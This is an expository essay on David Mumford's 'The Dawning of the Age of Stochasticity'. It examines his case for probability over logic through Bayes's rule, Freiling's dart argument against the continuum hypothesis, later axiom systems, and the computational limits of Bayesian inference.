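# David Mumford's "The Dawning of the Age of Stochasticity": probability as a basis for mathematics and a model of thought

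## What the essay claims: logic and probability as two accounts of thought

In *The Dawning of the Age of Stochasticity* (2000), the mathematician David Mumford argues that probability and statistics describe human thought better than logic does, and that mathematics should change to reflect this. "Stochastic" means involving chance, so a stochastic model gives probabilities for what may happen instead of the single answer an exact model gives. Mumford first delivered the essay as a lecture in Rome in May 1999, at a conference of the Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei on mathematics in the coming millennium. The Accademia printed it in December 2000, and the American Mathematical Society included it that year in the collection *Mathematics: Frontiers and Perspectives*.

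Mumford won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 1974 for work in algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. By the early 1980s, according to the BBVA Foundation, he had turned to computing and the brain, hoping to find a mathematical model that could simulate human thought. In *From Algebraic Geometry to Machine Learning* (2019), the physicist Michael Douglas recalls reading an early paper by John Hopfield on neural networks in Harvard's mathematics department in the spring of 1983, when Mumford, whom he did not know, asked to copy it. Mumford's later research was in computer vision and in pattern theory, Ulf Grenander's programme for describing the regularities of images, speech and other signals with probability models.

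Mumford admits that he is a convert to probability. In the 1970s he told a graduate student not to waste time on statistics because it was "all cookbook nonsense". He calls the essay a polemic and, borrowing a joke from Karen Uhlenbeck, another speaker at the conference, gives his talk a "hubris quotient" of 60, which is the 2,400 years his argument covers divided by his own 40 years of research. His web page *Non-Scholarly Works* lists the essay among his reflections on the profession, with the comment that he came upon probability in mid-career and has wondered whether it would come to dominate mathematics.

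Mumford holds that stochastic models and statistical reasoning are more relevant than exact models and logical reasoning to the world, to science and many parts of mathematics, and particularly to the computations in our own minds. "More relevant" is loose enough that this thesis would be hard to refute as it stands. He also makes three more definite claims: that differential equations model nature better with a random term in them, that random variables belong in the foundations of mathematics, and that thinking works by probabilistic inference. He expects people to come to see logic as "a beautiful elegant idealization", but he does not say that it is false.

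### Where the branches of mathematics come from

Mumford starts from Philip Davis and Reuben Hersh's definition of mathematics as the study of "mental objects with reproducible properties", and asks which human experiences produce such objects. Geometry grows out of the perception of space, which an infant of three to six months is developing when it learns that a certain arm movement brings both the feel of a rattle and the sight of it moving. This perception eventually leads to the geometer's spaces, which are made up of points. Analysis, the mathematics of continuous change, grows out of the experience of force, and its basic object is a function together with its rates of change. Algebra grows out of action, since people do things in a definite order and build complicated actions from simple ones. Counting is the first case a child meets. The basic object of algebra is a set of things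 with a rule for combining them.

In Mumford's scheme, logic comes from observing thought. Aristotle took as its basic object the proposition, a statement that is either true or false. Mumford thinks Aristotle was right to observe thought but abstracted the wrong object from it. In his account, to think is to weigh how likely various events are, given everything one knows, and then to sample, which means drawing one possibility at random according to those probabilities. The basic object is then the random variable, a quantity that has no fixed value but has a probability for each possible outcome. Mathematicians have a formal definition of it, which Mumford wants to demote. The place where a dart lands is a random variable. A doctor's diagnosis is a bolder example. Experience, reading, case history and test results leave the doctor with a range of more and less likely conditions, and the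 doctor names one. Mumford's plainest case is gambling, where people know that they are weighing odds.

This argument moves rather quickly from how people think to what mathematics should be about. A logician can accept that thought consists entirely of likelihoods and still deny that logic was ever meant to describe it. Gottlob Frege, whose predicate calculus appears on Mumford's list of logic's achievements, insisted that logic concerns what follows from what, regardless of how people think. On Frege's view, a mind that reasoned with probabilities would no more refute logic than a child's mistakes in addition refute arithmetic. Mumford's claim is easier to defend as psychology, where evidence could settle it.

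Mumford tells the history as a contest between two camps. Plato has Socrates say that a geometer who relied on plausibility would be worth nothing, and for most of the next two thousand years exact proof had more prestige. Girolamo Cardano, a master of algebra and a gambling addict, wrote the first analysis of the laws of chance in the 16th century but was ashamed to publish it, and it didn't appear until 1663. Around then John Graunt was compiling tables of London's deaths. Jacob Bernoulli later proved the law of large numbers, which justifies estimating a probability from observed frequencies. In the 18th century, Thomas Bayes argued for starting from a provisional probability and revising it as observations come in. Logic largely dominated the 19th century, with the work of George Boole, Frege and Georg Cantor. The programme reached its height in *Principia Mathematica*, where Bertrand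 Russell and Alfred North Whitehead proved 1 + 1 = 2 in the second volume. Meanwhile Josiah Willard Gibbs was building probability models of gases with enormous numbers of variables. Mumford criticizes statisticians most harshly. Ronald Fisher and his followers allowed statistical inference only in fully repeatable situations, which in Mumford's view separated it from real thought, since real situations never repeat. Some of the history's main figures don't fit neatly into two camps. Carl Friedrich Gauss excelled in both, and once measured the triangle between three mountain peaks to test whether space is Euclidean. Bernoulli's law is itself a theorem with a deductive proof.

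### Tolstoi and the half-wit

To show what goes wrong when people reason about ordinary life by logic, Mumford takes an argument from the Boston Driver's Handbook. In slightly altered wording, its six premises are:

1. Tolstoi was a genius.
2. Only geniuses can truly appreciate Tolstoi.
3. Every genius is eccentric in some way.
4. Tolstoi sang the blues.
5. For every eccentric blues singer there is some half-wit who appreciates him.
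6. All eccentrics think they own the road.

The conclusion is that some half-wit thinks he owns the road. The argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if all the premises are. Tolstoi was a genius (1), so he was eccentric (3). He also sang the blues (4), so some half-wit appreciates him (5). Only geniuses can appreciate him (2), so the half-wit is a genius. The half-wit is therefore eccentric (3) and thinks he owns the road (6).

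Mumford argues that everyday generalisations hold only in some contexts and with some degree of plausibility, so stringing many of them together "is bound to create nonsense". However, the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is never more than the sum of the uncertainties of its premises, where uncertainty is 1 minus probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) traces this result to Patrick Suppes in 1966. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, explains the proof with a matchbox. Two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 long, placed lengthwise in a box of length 1, must overlap by at least 0.7. The lengths stand for the probabilities of two premises, and the overlap for the probability that both are true. Each further premise can reduce the overlap by no more than its own uncertainty, and the conclusion is at least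 as probable as all the premises being true.

If each of the six premises has a probability of 0.9, their uncertainties add up to 6 × 0.1 = 0.6, so the conclusion is guaranteed a probability of only 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. This is the worst case, in which no two premises fail together and the conclusion fails whenever one of them does. If the premises failed independently, all six would hold with probability 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. The conclusion may be more probable than either figure, since half-wits can think they own the road for reasons that have nothing to do with Tolstoi. But each added premise at 0.9 lowers the guaranteed minimum by 0.1, so with ten premises it is zero. Edgington's extreme case is a lottery with a million tickets. For each ticket, it is almost certain that the ticket will not win, yet the conclusion that no ticket will win is practically certain to be false.

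Mumford is right that long chains of plausible statements are weak, but it doesn't follow that deduction is the wrong tool. Edgington draws nearly the opposite lesson, because validity limits how much probability can be lost between premises and conclusion. Suppose Mary is 90% likely to get a higher mark than John in a test, and John is 80% likely to get a higher mark than Sue. Then Mary must be at least 70% likely to get a higher mark than Sue. If these were instead their chances of winning tennis matches, nothing would follow about Mary and Sue, since Mary can beat John, John can beat Sue, and Sue can still beat Mary.

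Even the Tolstoi argument is useful. Halfway through, it deduces that some half-wit is a genius. Anyone certain that no such person exists must conclude that premises 1 to 5 cannot all be true. By the matchbox rule, the uncertainties of the five premises must then add up to at least 1, so at least one premise should have a probability of 0.8 or less. The deduction therefore shows that nobody with that certainty can consistently give all five premises a probability of 0.9, even though this looked like a modest set of beliefs.

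Mumford also suspects that "eccentrics" means something different in premise 3 than in premise 6. If so, the argument is invalid and the limit on uncertainty does not apply. Assigning probabilities to the premises would not fix this.

### Holmes and the burglar alarm

For contrast, Mumford retells a story from *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988), by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Watson telephones Holmes at his office to say that the burglar alarm at Holmes's house is going off. Holmes gets ready to rush home, then remembers that Watson is a practical joker. He rings another neighbour, Mrs Gibbons, who is tipsy and rants about crime, and he gathers that she has heard the alarm too. Then he remembers reading in the alarm's manual that an earthquake can set it off. An earthquake ought to be on the news, so he turns on the radio.

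Each step changes how likely a burglary is in Holmes's eyes, and Bayes's rule gives the size of the change. Write B for a burglary and A for the alarm sounding. P(B), the prior, is the probability of a burglary before the evidence comes in. P(B | A), the posterior, is its probability once Holmes knows that the alarm has sounded. The rule is

P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B) / P(A)

Here P(A | B) is the probability that the alarm sounds if there is a burglary, so the numerator is the probability that a burglary happens and the alarm sounds. The denominator, P(A), is the probability that the alarm sounds for any reason. It equals the numerator plus the matching product for nights without a burglary, P(not B) × P(A | not B).

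Mumford attaches no figures to the story. Suppose that burglars come on 1 night in 10,000, and that the alarm sounds in 95% of burglaries and on 1% of other nights. Then

P(B | A) = (0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0094

or about 0.94%. In a million nights there would be 100 burglaries, 95 of them with an alarm, against 9,999 false alarms. The alarm has made a burglary about 94 times as likely as before, and it is still very unlikely. A lot depends on the prior. The University of Washington's *Simplest Diagnostic Case*, a teaching example, has the same alarm in a neighbourhood with burglaries on 1 night in 1,000, and there the posterior is 8.7%. Holmes, besides, has only Watson's word for the alarm, and Watson might ring on a quiet night for fun, so after the first call his figure should be lower than 0.94%.

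News of an earthquake lowers the probability of a burglary again. The alarm was good evidence of a burglary because it seldom sounds without one. During an earthquake it may well sound whether or not there is a burglar, so it is much weaker evidence, and the posterior falls back towards 1 in 10,000. Kim and Pearl told an earlier version of the story in a 1983 conference paper, *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems*, where they describe the radio report as "explaining away" the alarm. Burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated, so news of an earthquake changes how likely Holmes thinks a burglary is only once he has heard about the alarm.

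A Bayesian network is a diagram of these connections. Each node stands for an event or other variable, arrows run from causes to their effects and never form a loop, and each node has the probabilities of its event for every combination of its direct causes. Holmes's network has six nodes. He knows what Watson and Mrs Gibbons said, and he is judging how likely the alarm, the burglary, the earthquake and the radio report are. Six yes-or-no events have 64 combinations, so a full table would need 63 probabilities. The network needs 12: one each for the burglary and the earthquake, four for the alarm because it has two possible causes, and two each for Watson, Mrs Gibbons and the radio. Kim and Pearl run the arrows from cause to effect because people usually find it easier to judge how often a burglary would set off an alarm than how often an alarm means a burglary. Holmes can still reason in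 both directions, from a telephone call back to its causes and from an earthquake forward to the radio report.

The earthquake example is Mumford's best evidence against deduction as a description of thought. In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. But Holmes's suspicion rises with one piece of news and falls with the next, as anybody's would. Some logical systems, such as Raymond Reiter's default logic, partly answer this objection by letting a new premise cancel an old conclusion, though Pearl's book has a section on their problems. The story is also fictional, and Pearl used it to illustrate a method he was developing. It makes a good case that Holmes ought to reason this way, but it doesn't show whether real minds can do so with millions of variables instead of six.

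Probability still depends on logic. By the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition, a probability function over statements must give every logical truth the value 1, and when two statements cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true must be the sum of their probabilities. Applying those rules requires knowing which statements are logical truths and which pairs are incompatible. The encyclopedia also partly supports Mumford, since it treats true and false as the probabilities 1 and 0, which makes classical logic the special case with no uncertainty. But Bayes's rule is a theorem, and Holmes's 0.94% follows from the three starting figures by deduction.

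## Should random variables be basic objects of mathematics?

In the standard theory, a random variable is a function on a probability space, usually written Ω. A probability space is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each event, where an event is a set of outcomes. Ω as a whole has probability 1. When events exclude one another, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities, even for an infinite list of events. Mathematicians call this rule countable additivity. A random variable with values in a set X is a measurable function from Ω to X, which means that for any reasonable range of values, the outcomes that give a value in that range form an event and so have a probability. For the total of two dice, Ω contains 36 equally likely pairs and the function adds the two numbers in each pair. Three of the pairs add up to 4, so a total of 4 has probability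 3/36. Andrei Kolmogorov published this framework in 1933, and Shafer and Vovk's *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2003) describes it as a synthesis of work by Émile Borel and many others.

Mumford objects that Ω is hardly used and that often nobody can know what it is. Ω is easy to write down for dice, but for a doctor's diagnosis it would have to be the doctor's whole model of how the world works. In practice, mathematicians treat a random variable as if it were a member of X whose value is not yet fixed. Mumford compares it to a generic point in algebraic geometry, and he returned to the comparison in *Numbers and the World* (2023), a book of essays from his blog. In *On Numbers and the World*, a review of the book, Mazur explains that a generic point "hovers" over all the ordinary points of a space, as a random variable might hover over the ordinary numbers. In chapter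 13 of the book, Mumford writes that random variables "must be treated as a third type of variable", alongside real numbers and integers.

Ω is useful, however, for connecting random variables with each other. Each die in a pair has the same probabilities whether the two roll independently or are rigged to match. The difference shows only when both dice are treated as functions on the same Ω, so a theory without Ω needs another way to express it.

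### Two ways to write the same fact

One style of probability theory replaces random variables with their distributions, the tables or curves of probabilities for their values, while the other works with the variables directly. Mumford illustrates the contrast with infinitely divisible variables. A variable is infinitely divisible if, for every n, it has the same distribution as a sum of n independent variables that share one distribution.

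A Poisson variable is a simple case. It counts events that arrive at random at a steady average rate, such as telephone calls. Suppose calls arrive at an average of one an hour, and let N be the number in three hours. N is a Poisson variable of mean 3, and it is the sum of the counts for the separate hours:

N = N₁ + N₂ + N₃

where the three counts are independent Poisson variables of mean 1. To state the same fact with distributions, write q(k) = e⁻¹/k! for the probability of k calls in one hour, and p(k) = e⁻³3ᵏ/k! for the probability of k calls in three. The distribution of a sum of two independent counts is the convolution of their distributions:

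(q ∗ q)(k) = q(0)q(k) + q(1)q(k−1) + … + q(k)q(0)

The fact about N then becomes p = q ∗ q ∗ q. For k = 2, either both calls come in one hour (three ways, each with probability e⁻³/2) or they come in two different hours (three ways, each with probability e⁻³). The total is 4.5e⁻³, or about 0.224, which agrees with the formula for p(2).

Mumford's main example is the Lévy–Khintchine theorem, which describes every infinitely divisible random variable. It can be stated as an integral formula for the Fourier transform of the variable's distribution, or as a way to write the variable itself as the sum of a constant, a multiple of a normal (bell-curve) variable, and a collection of random jumps that arrive like the telephone calls, with a correction to make the sum converge. Mumford finds the second version "infinitely clearer", and it does seem clearer. But both versions are theorems of ordinary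 measure theory, so the example is a good reason to write probability in terms of random variables but gives little reason to change the axioms.

### A logic with random constants

Mumford proposes changing the axioms and sketches a system he calls a stochastic predicate calculus. Predicate calculus is the usual formal language of mathematics, with symbols for "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists". Mumford adds random constants, which are names for particular random variables, and a function p that gives every complete statement a truth value from 0 to 1. If x is the roll of a fair die, then p(x is even) = 1/2. A statement without random constants must have the value 0 or 1.

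He also wants an axiom of continuity:

p(F(n) for some n) = the least upper bound, over all m, of p(F(n) for some n < m)

Let F(n) be the statement that toss n of a fair coin is heads. The probability of at least one head in the first m tosses is 1 − 1/2ᵐ. The least upper bound of these probabilities is 1, so by the axiom, heads comes up sooner or later with probability 1. The axiom plays the role of countable additivity. Other axioms provide coins of every bias and a continuum, the line of real numbers, which Mumford describes loosely as "exactly a thing you can throw darts at". For each probability a strictly between 0 and 1, there is exactly one point on the line such that the dart lands before it with probability a.

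Mumford uses Ω again when he explains what the formulas mean, since he interprets random constants as functions on probability spaces. He can still treat random variables as basic, just as geometers can leave "point" undefined in their axioms and use pairs of numbers as a model.

The rule about 0 and 1 is a more serious limitation, because it leaves no room for doubt about unproved theorems. Fermat's Last Theorem contains no random constants, so it already had the value 1 in 1990, when nobody could prove it. A mathematician who was 90% sure of it could not have expressed this as p = 0.9. Mumford adopts the physicist E. T. Jaynes's view that probabilities measure plausibility, but his p measures only uncertainty from random constants. His theory is inspired by how people think, yet it leaves out much of the everyday reasoning of mathematicians.

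### Two darts against the continuum hypothesis

Mumford's boldest argument for his proposal concerns the sizes of infinite sets. A set is countable if a list, possibly infinite, can include all its members. The whole numbers are countable, but the real numbers are not. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can neither refute nor prove it. ZFC includes the axiom of choice, which allows a mathematician to pick one member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even without a rule for picking.

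Freiling (1986), in *Axioms of symmetry*, gave what he called a "simple philosophical 'proof'" that the hypothesis is false. In Mumford's version it goes as follows:

1. By the axiom of choice, the points between 0 and 1 have a well-ordering, an order in which every non-empty set of points has a first member. This order has nothing to do with left and right.
2. If the continuum hypothesis is true, some well-ordering puts only countably many points before any given point.
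3. Two players throw darts independently, and the darts land at x and y. Unless they hit the same point, which has probability 0, one of the points comes before the other in the ordering.
4. Treat y as the first throw. The points before y are now a fixed countable set. Intervals of length ε/2, ε/4, ε/8 and so on can cover such a set, and ε can be as small as one likes, so the set has length 0. The probability that x lands in it is therefore 0.
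5. The throws are independent, so x could equally well be the first throw. By the same argument, the probability that y comes before x is 0.
6. Almost surely, then, neither point comes before the other. This contradicts step 3, so the continuum hypothesis is false.

Mumford wonders why this result is not as famous as those of Gödel and Cohen. He compares the continuum hypothesis to the question of how many angels can stand on the head of a pin, and thinks it goes away once we accept random variables as real things.

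Most set theorists reject the argument's move from step 4 to step 6. Each pair (x, y) is a point in the unit square, and the pairs in which x comes before y form a region of it. On a horizontal line y is fixed, and the part of the line in the region is countable, so its length is 0. On a vertical line x is fixed, and the region contains all but countably many points of the line, so the length is 1. By Fubini's theorem, if the region has an area, the average of the horizontal lengths and the average of the vertical lengths must both equal it. But these averages are 0 and 1, so the region has no area and "x comes before y" has no probability. Each step is correct once one dart has landed, but the two can't be combined into a probability for both throws.

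Morton (2013), in *Throwing Darts at a Ruler*, traces the problem to independence. The points x and y are independent, but the sets of points up to x and up to y are not, because one always contains the other. Morton concludes that "x is not before y" and "y is not before x" each have probability 1 and yet exclude each other. This can't be right as it stands, because by Edgington's matchbox rule, if two statements each have probability 1, so does their conjunction. It is safer to say that neither statement has a probability.

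Freiling turned the intuition into an axiom. It says that if a rule f assigns a countable set of real numbers f(x) to each real number x, then there are two different numbers x and y such that y is not in f(x) and x is not in f(y). *Is the dream solution of the continuum hypothesis attainable?* (Hamkins, 2012) shows that within ZFC this axiom is equivalent to denying the continuum hypothesis. If the hypothesis holds, let f(x) be the set of points before x in the well-ordering, and the axiom fails. If the hypothesis is false, take a set of real numbers of the smallest uncountable size. The sets that f assigns to its members together cannot cover the line, so some y lies outside all of them. Since f(y) is countable, the chosen set contains some x other than y that is not in f(y), and this x and y satisfy the axiom. Accepting the axiom in ZFC therefore amounts to rejecting the continuum hypothesis,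 so the case for doing so rests entirely on the intuition about darts.

Freiling expected the complaint about measurability. He replied that his intuition comes before measure theory, and that similar intuitions are why mathematicians ask for countable additivity. Hamkins answers that set theorists have too much experience of mathematical worlds in which the continuum hypothesis is true to accept a principle that rules them out. They tend to present the darts as a warning about non-measurable sets. Hamkins seems right about how set theorists will react, but this answers Mumford less well, because Mumford wants to change the set theory they are used to.

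A more awkward objection is that the same intuition leads to a paradox even without the continuum hypothesis. A contributor to the 2012 mailing-list thread *Throwing Darts, Time, and the Infinite* took a set A of the smallest size that a set without measure 0 can have, and well-ordered it so that the points before any given point have measure 0. If we count only the darts that land in A, the paradox returns. (A may be non-measurable, so this version also relies on intuition about where darts can land.) Morton similarly points out that if f may assign any set smaller than the whole line, the axiom contradicts choice. The dart intuition therefore seems to conflict more with the axiom of choice than with the continuum hypothesis.

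Readers discussed the essay in August 2006 on Foundations of Mathematics, an email list for logicians, after John Baldwin posted a link to it and called its history tendentious and its disproof intriguing. In posts titled *Mumford on the foundations of Mathematics*, Chow (2006) pointed out that the argument was Freiling's and that the list had discussed it two years earlier, while Waaldijk (2006) raised a simpler worry by asking what "pick a random real number" means. He added that a real dart has a width, and that Mumford gives no reason to think a throw can hit exactly one real number. Ozkural (2006) replied that a uniform distribution on an interval poses only a philosophical problem, not a mathematical one. Ozkural is right about the mathematics, but Freiling's defence relies on physical intuition, and no physical throw gives the infinitely many digits of a real number.

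### Infinitely many darts against the axiom of choice

Freiling also considered an infinite sequence of darts, x₁, x₂, x₃, …. Let f assign a set of measure 0 to every infinite sequence of points. His stronger axiom is that there is a sequence of throws in which no dart lands in the set that f assigns to the sequence of all the other darts.

This axiom contradicts the axiom of choice. Put two sequences in the same family if they agree from some position onwards, and use choice to pick one representative from each family. Let f assign to each sequence the set of points that appear in its family's representative. This set is countable, so it has measure 0. Now throw the darts and remove one. The remaining sequence belongs to the same family whichever dart is removed, because removing dart 1 and removing dart k leave sequences that agree from position k onwards. So the representative is always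 the same, and it contains all but finitely many of the darts. Any dart it contains has landed in the set that f assigns to the sequence of other darts, which the axiom about darts forbids.

Mumford and Friedman (2026), in *A Foundation for the Core Mathematician*, use a trick they learned from the statistician Persi Diaconis to make the axiom of choice look at fault. Someone hides an infinite sequence of real numbers in boxes. A magician opens all but one and names the number in the unopened box, with a chance of error as small as anyone likes. The axiom of choice lets the magician fix in advance a representative for each class of sequences that differ from one another in only finitely many places. The magician divides the boxes into, say, 100 infinite rows, picks one row at random, opens the other 99, and notes the last position, M, at which any of them differs from its representative.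 The magician then opens the picked row after position M + 1, which identifies its representative, and guesses that the number at M + 1 matches. The guess can fail only if the picked row's last difference from its representative comes later than that of every other row, which is true of at most one row in 100.

### The 2026 foundation

Mumford wrote this paper with the set theorist Sy-David Friedman and posted it in May 2026. They take the side of the darts. Their aim is a foundation for "core" mathematics, which is mainly about the whole numbers, the real numbers and what can be built from them. The axioms are:

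- the uncontroversial axioms of ZFC: sets with the same members are equal, membership has no infinite descending chains, pairs and unions of sets exist, and so does an infinite set;
- the set of real numbers exists and satisfies Freiling's axiom for infinitely many darts;
- dependent choice, which allows an infinite sequence of choices, each depending on the one before;
- comprehension and collection, which allow mathematicians to form sets with formulas.

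The system drops the full axiom of choice and the power set axiom, by which every set has a set of all its subsets. The real numbers already supply all the sets of whole numbers, but the system does not require a set of all sets of real numbers. Without full choice, some pairs of infinite sets have sizes that cannot be compared, and a vector space need not have a basis. Mumford and Friedman think core mathematics can be done without these results.

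To defend the dart axiom, they appeal to relativity. They place the throwers so far apart that neither could learn of the other's throw before making their own, even from a signal travelling at the speed of light. Both throwers know f in advance, but neither can know the set that the other's dart has produced. For infinitely many darts, they imagine an army of throwers on different planets. The distance stops information from passing between the throwers, but it does not remove the connection between the two sets in Freiling's argument, which, as Morton had already observed, is logical and not causal.

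Their appendix has a better argument, which assumes that every set of real numbers is measurable. With all the other darts fixed, dart k has probability 0 of landing in its forbidden set. Fubini's theorem applies under this assumption, so the probability is still 0 when all the darts are random. There are countably many darts, so the probability that any of them lands in its forbidden set is also 0, and almost every sequence of throws satisfies the axiom. Robert Solovay published a model of set theory in 1970 in which every set of real numbers is measurable.

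Mumford and Friedman describe two kinds of model. The main one starts with the real numbers and repeatedly adds the sets that formulas can define from what is already there. It stops at the first stage that adds no new set of real numbers. The other, adapted from Solovay's model, is as small as possible. Seen from outside, even its real numbers are countable, though the model contains no list of them. To show that their axioms are consistent, they assume that ZFC remains consistent when an inaccessible cardinal is added, an infinite size too large to reach by taking power sets and unions of smaller sets. They say that set theorists universally accept this assumption and that weaker ones would do. Their proof therefore uses a theory with very large sets to justify a foundation without them, although this is a common way to prove consistency.

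The new axioms do not fully refute the continuum hypothesis either. They imply that the real numbers have no well-ordering, so the form of the hypothesis in Freiling's argument is false. But without the full axiom of choice, the claim that no intermediate size exists is a separate question. That claim holds in Solovay's model but fails in another model from the appendix, which contains an uncountable, well-ordered set of real numbers that cannot be as large as the whole line. Chow (2011), in *Question about Freiling's axiom of symmetry*, had already argued that the dart axiom is no evidence against this second form, and that it confirms only that choice "and probability don't mix well".

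In 2000 Mumford thought that either choice or power sets would have to go, and he preferred to drop power sets. The 2026 system drops general power sets and full choice. It also gives random variables a smaller role than he once wanted, with no random constants and no truth values between 0 and 1. Its dart axiom asserts only that a certain sequence of ordinary real numbers exists. Mumford and Friedman also want a foundation in which every conjecture is definitely true or false. Chance is the reason for accepting the dart axiom, but it does not appear in the system's language, so the system does not include the third type of variable that Mumford asked for in 2023.

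### Random variables without a probability space

*Synthesising Random Variables*, a September 2025 talk by the mathematician Alex Simpson, comes closer to that request. It leaves "random variable" undefined and gives axioms for what one can do with random variables. For every set A there is a set of random variables with values in A. Each has a law, which gives a probability to every subset of A. Two random variables are equal exactly when they agree with probability 1. One axiom provides a fair coin. Another provides, for any X and Y, a variable that has the same law as X and is independent of Y. Dependent choice then yields an infinite sequence of independent tosses, and Simpson also constructs Brownian motion, the random path of a constantly jittering particle.

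Simpson's system deals with the problem of the two dice by treating independence as a property that a pair of random variables may or may not have. A further axiom makes every random variable a function of some infinite sequence of fair coin tosses, which brings back something like Ω in a form that anybody can describe. Like Mumford and Friedman's system, Simpson's keeps dependent choice but drops the full axiom of choice, which would make it impossible to assign probabilities to all subsets. Simpson keeps power sets, however, whereas Mumford preferred in 2000 to give them up. He also uses ordinary logic, in which a statement about probabilities is either true or false. The slides list a full write-up and the detailed development of probability theory as future work, so it is too early to tell how much simpler the subject would become.

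## Is thinking Bayesian inference?

Mumford hypothesizes that people think by building probability models and reasoning from them with Bayes's rule. For this to be right, probability must be the correct way to handle degrees of plausibility. A brain must also be able to store a probability model of the world, draw conclusions from it quickly enough to be useful, and learn it from experience. Earlier schools all announced too soon that they had the key to thought, and Mumford claims only that his ideas seem to be on the right track.

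### Why plausibilities should be probabilities

The argument for probability comes from Jaynes (1995), who in *Probability Theory* imagines designing a robot that reasons about statements it is unsure of. The robot must represent plausibility with real numbers and agree roughly with common sense. It must also be consistent, which means reaching the same answer by every route, using all its relevant evidence, and treating equivalent states of knowledge alike. Jaynes argues that only the rules of probability satisfy these conditions.

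The proof goes back to a 1946 paper by Richard Cox. Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, sets out five assumptions behind it, where (A | X) is the plausibility of A given information X:

1. (A | X) is a single real number.
2. Plausibilities respect ordinary logic, so that equivalent statements, for example, are equally plausible.
3. The plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A, and never rises when that of A rises.
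4. The possible plausibilities leave no gaps in their range, and three statements can have any combination of them.
5. (A and B | X) = F((A | B, X), (B | X)), where F is continuous and rises when either of its inputs does.

There are two ways to work out the plausibility of "A and B and C", depending on which pair is combined first. Both must give the same result, so F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z). For any F that meets this condition and assumption 5, one can rescale the plausibilities so that F becomes multiplication, which gives p(A and B | X) = p(A | B, X) × p(B | X). A similar argument about negation gives p(not A | X) = 1 − p(A | X), and Bayes's rule follows.

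Some of the assumptions are open to dispute. Joseph Halpern constructed a counterexample that satisfies all the assumptions except the fourth, which he considers unreasonable for problems with finitely many statements. Van Horn replies that a logic that works in only one domain has little value. Glenn Shafer doubts that a single number can express ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about life around the star Sirius might give it a probability of 1/2, but only 1/3 after listing the possibilities as life, planets without life, and no planets. Van Horn answers that the list adds the information that life needs planets.

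Even if all five assumptions hold, the theorem is about how people ought to reason. Jaynes says his subject is not psychology, and remarks that politicians and salesmen know how easily clever wording leads people to break his rules. Mumford, too, calls probability the "normative theory of plausibility", so he needs other evidence that people actually think this way. Jaynes is also an odd ally because his robot reasons only about statements that are definitely true or false, which he calls Aristotelian, and Mumford wants to replace these with random variables.

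### Storing a model of the world

For a hundred yes-or-no variables, a full table of probabilities would need 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 numbers, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰, and Mumford expects a mind to deal with millions of variables. His solution is the Gibbs model, in which the logarithm of the probability is a sum of terms that each involve only a few variables:

Prob(x) = (1/Z) e^(−Σ E_C(x_C))

Here x is a combination of values, one for every variable, and the sum runs over small groups C of variables. Each E_C depends only on the values in its group, and a higher sum makes the combination less probable. The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For example, let two neighbouring pixels each be black or white, with E equal to 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Then Z = 2 + 2e⁻¹ ≈ 2.74, so each matching combination has probability of about 0.37 and each mismatched one about 0.13.

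A model with one term for each of 100 variables and one for each of their 4,950 pairs needs only 5,050 numbers. But Z is still a sum over all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Comparing the probabilities of two combinations is easy because Z cancels out, but finding the probability of either one is much harder because it requires Z.

A Gibbs model also fixes in advance which variables affect each other directly. A nose can be anywhere in a photograph, so no fixed group of pixels stands for it. Mumford therefore thought models need "dynamic links", extra variables that bind parts into wholes. One link might point to the word that is the subject of a sentence, and another might group the pixels that show the same object in the left-eye and right-eye images.

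Mumford's worked example is face recognition. A program starts with a template face and warps it smoothly onto the face in the photograph, as if stretching a rubber mask. The variables are the final positions of reference points on the template and coefficients for the lighting. The log-probability is again a sum of terms, which measure how well the warped photograph fits a blend of template faces under different lights. A good warp also identifies which pixels are the nose. In *The Convergence of AI code and Cortical Functioning*, Mumford (2020) accepts that such structure may be only implicit in thought, since language models learn grammar without an explicit diagram.

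### Finding the best explanation in time

Mumford says the task is very often to find the most probable values of the unknown variables given the observed ones. He describes three standard methods. Gradient descent improves a guess in small steps, so it can get stuck at an explanation that is better than all its neighbours but worse than one further away. Dynamic programming solves the problem one variable at a time. For a chain of 100 yes-or-no variables, each linked only to the next, it examines about 400 pairs of values instead of 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. However, the variables must have a natural linear order, as the sounds of speech do. Markov chain Monte Carlo moves at random among the combinations and spends more time on the probable ones, but it tends to be very slow.

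Mumford put his hope in particle filtering, which keeps perhaps 100 or 1,000 weighted guesses at once. To follow a person through a video, a program starts with many guesses about the person's position. At each new frame, it moves every guess as the person might have moved, gives more weight to those that fit the picture, and replaces poor guesses with copies of good ones. An unlikely guess can remain for a while and become the most likely when new evidence arrives. Michael Isard and Andrew Blake used this method to track several moving people, a task at which older methods that assume a single bell curve typically fail.

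A thousand guesses are too few when there are many variables. If a guess has an even chance of being right about each of 20 independent yes-or-no variables, only about one guess in a million is right about all 20.

Bayesian inference also faces a theoretical obstacle. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would solve a huge family of other problems quickly. One of these is 3-SAT, the problem of making variables true or false to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. A network can represent a 3-SAT problem with a fair coin toss for each variable, a node for each condition, and a final node that is true if all the conditions hold. The final node has a probability above zero exactly when the problem has a solution. If Holmes learned that this node was true, the most probable explanation would be a solution.

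Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that even approximating a conditional probability to within any fixed error smaller than 1/2 is NP-hard. These results rule out a fast general method if P and NP are different, which is still an open question.

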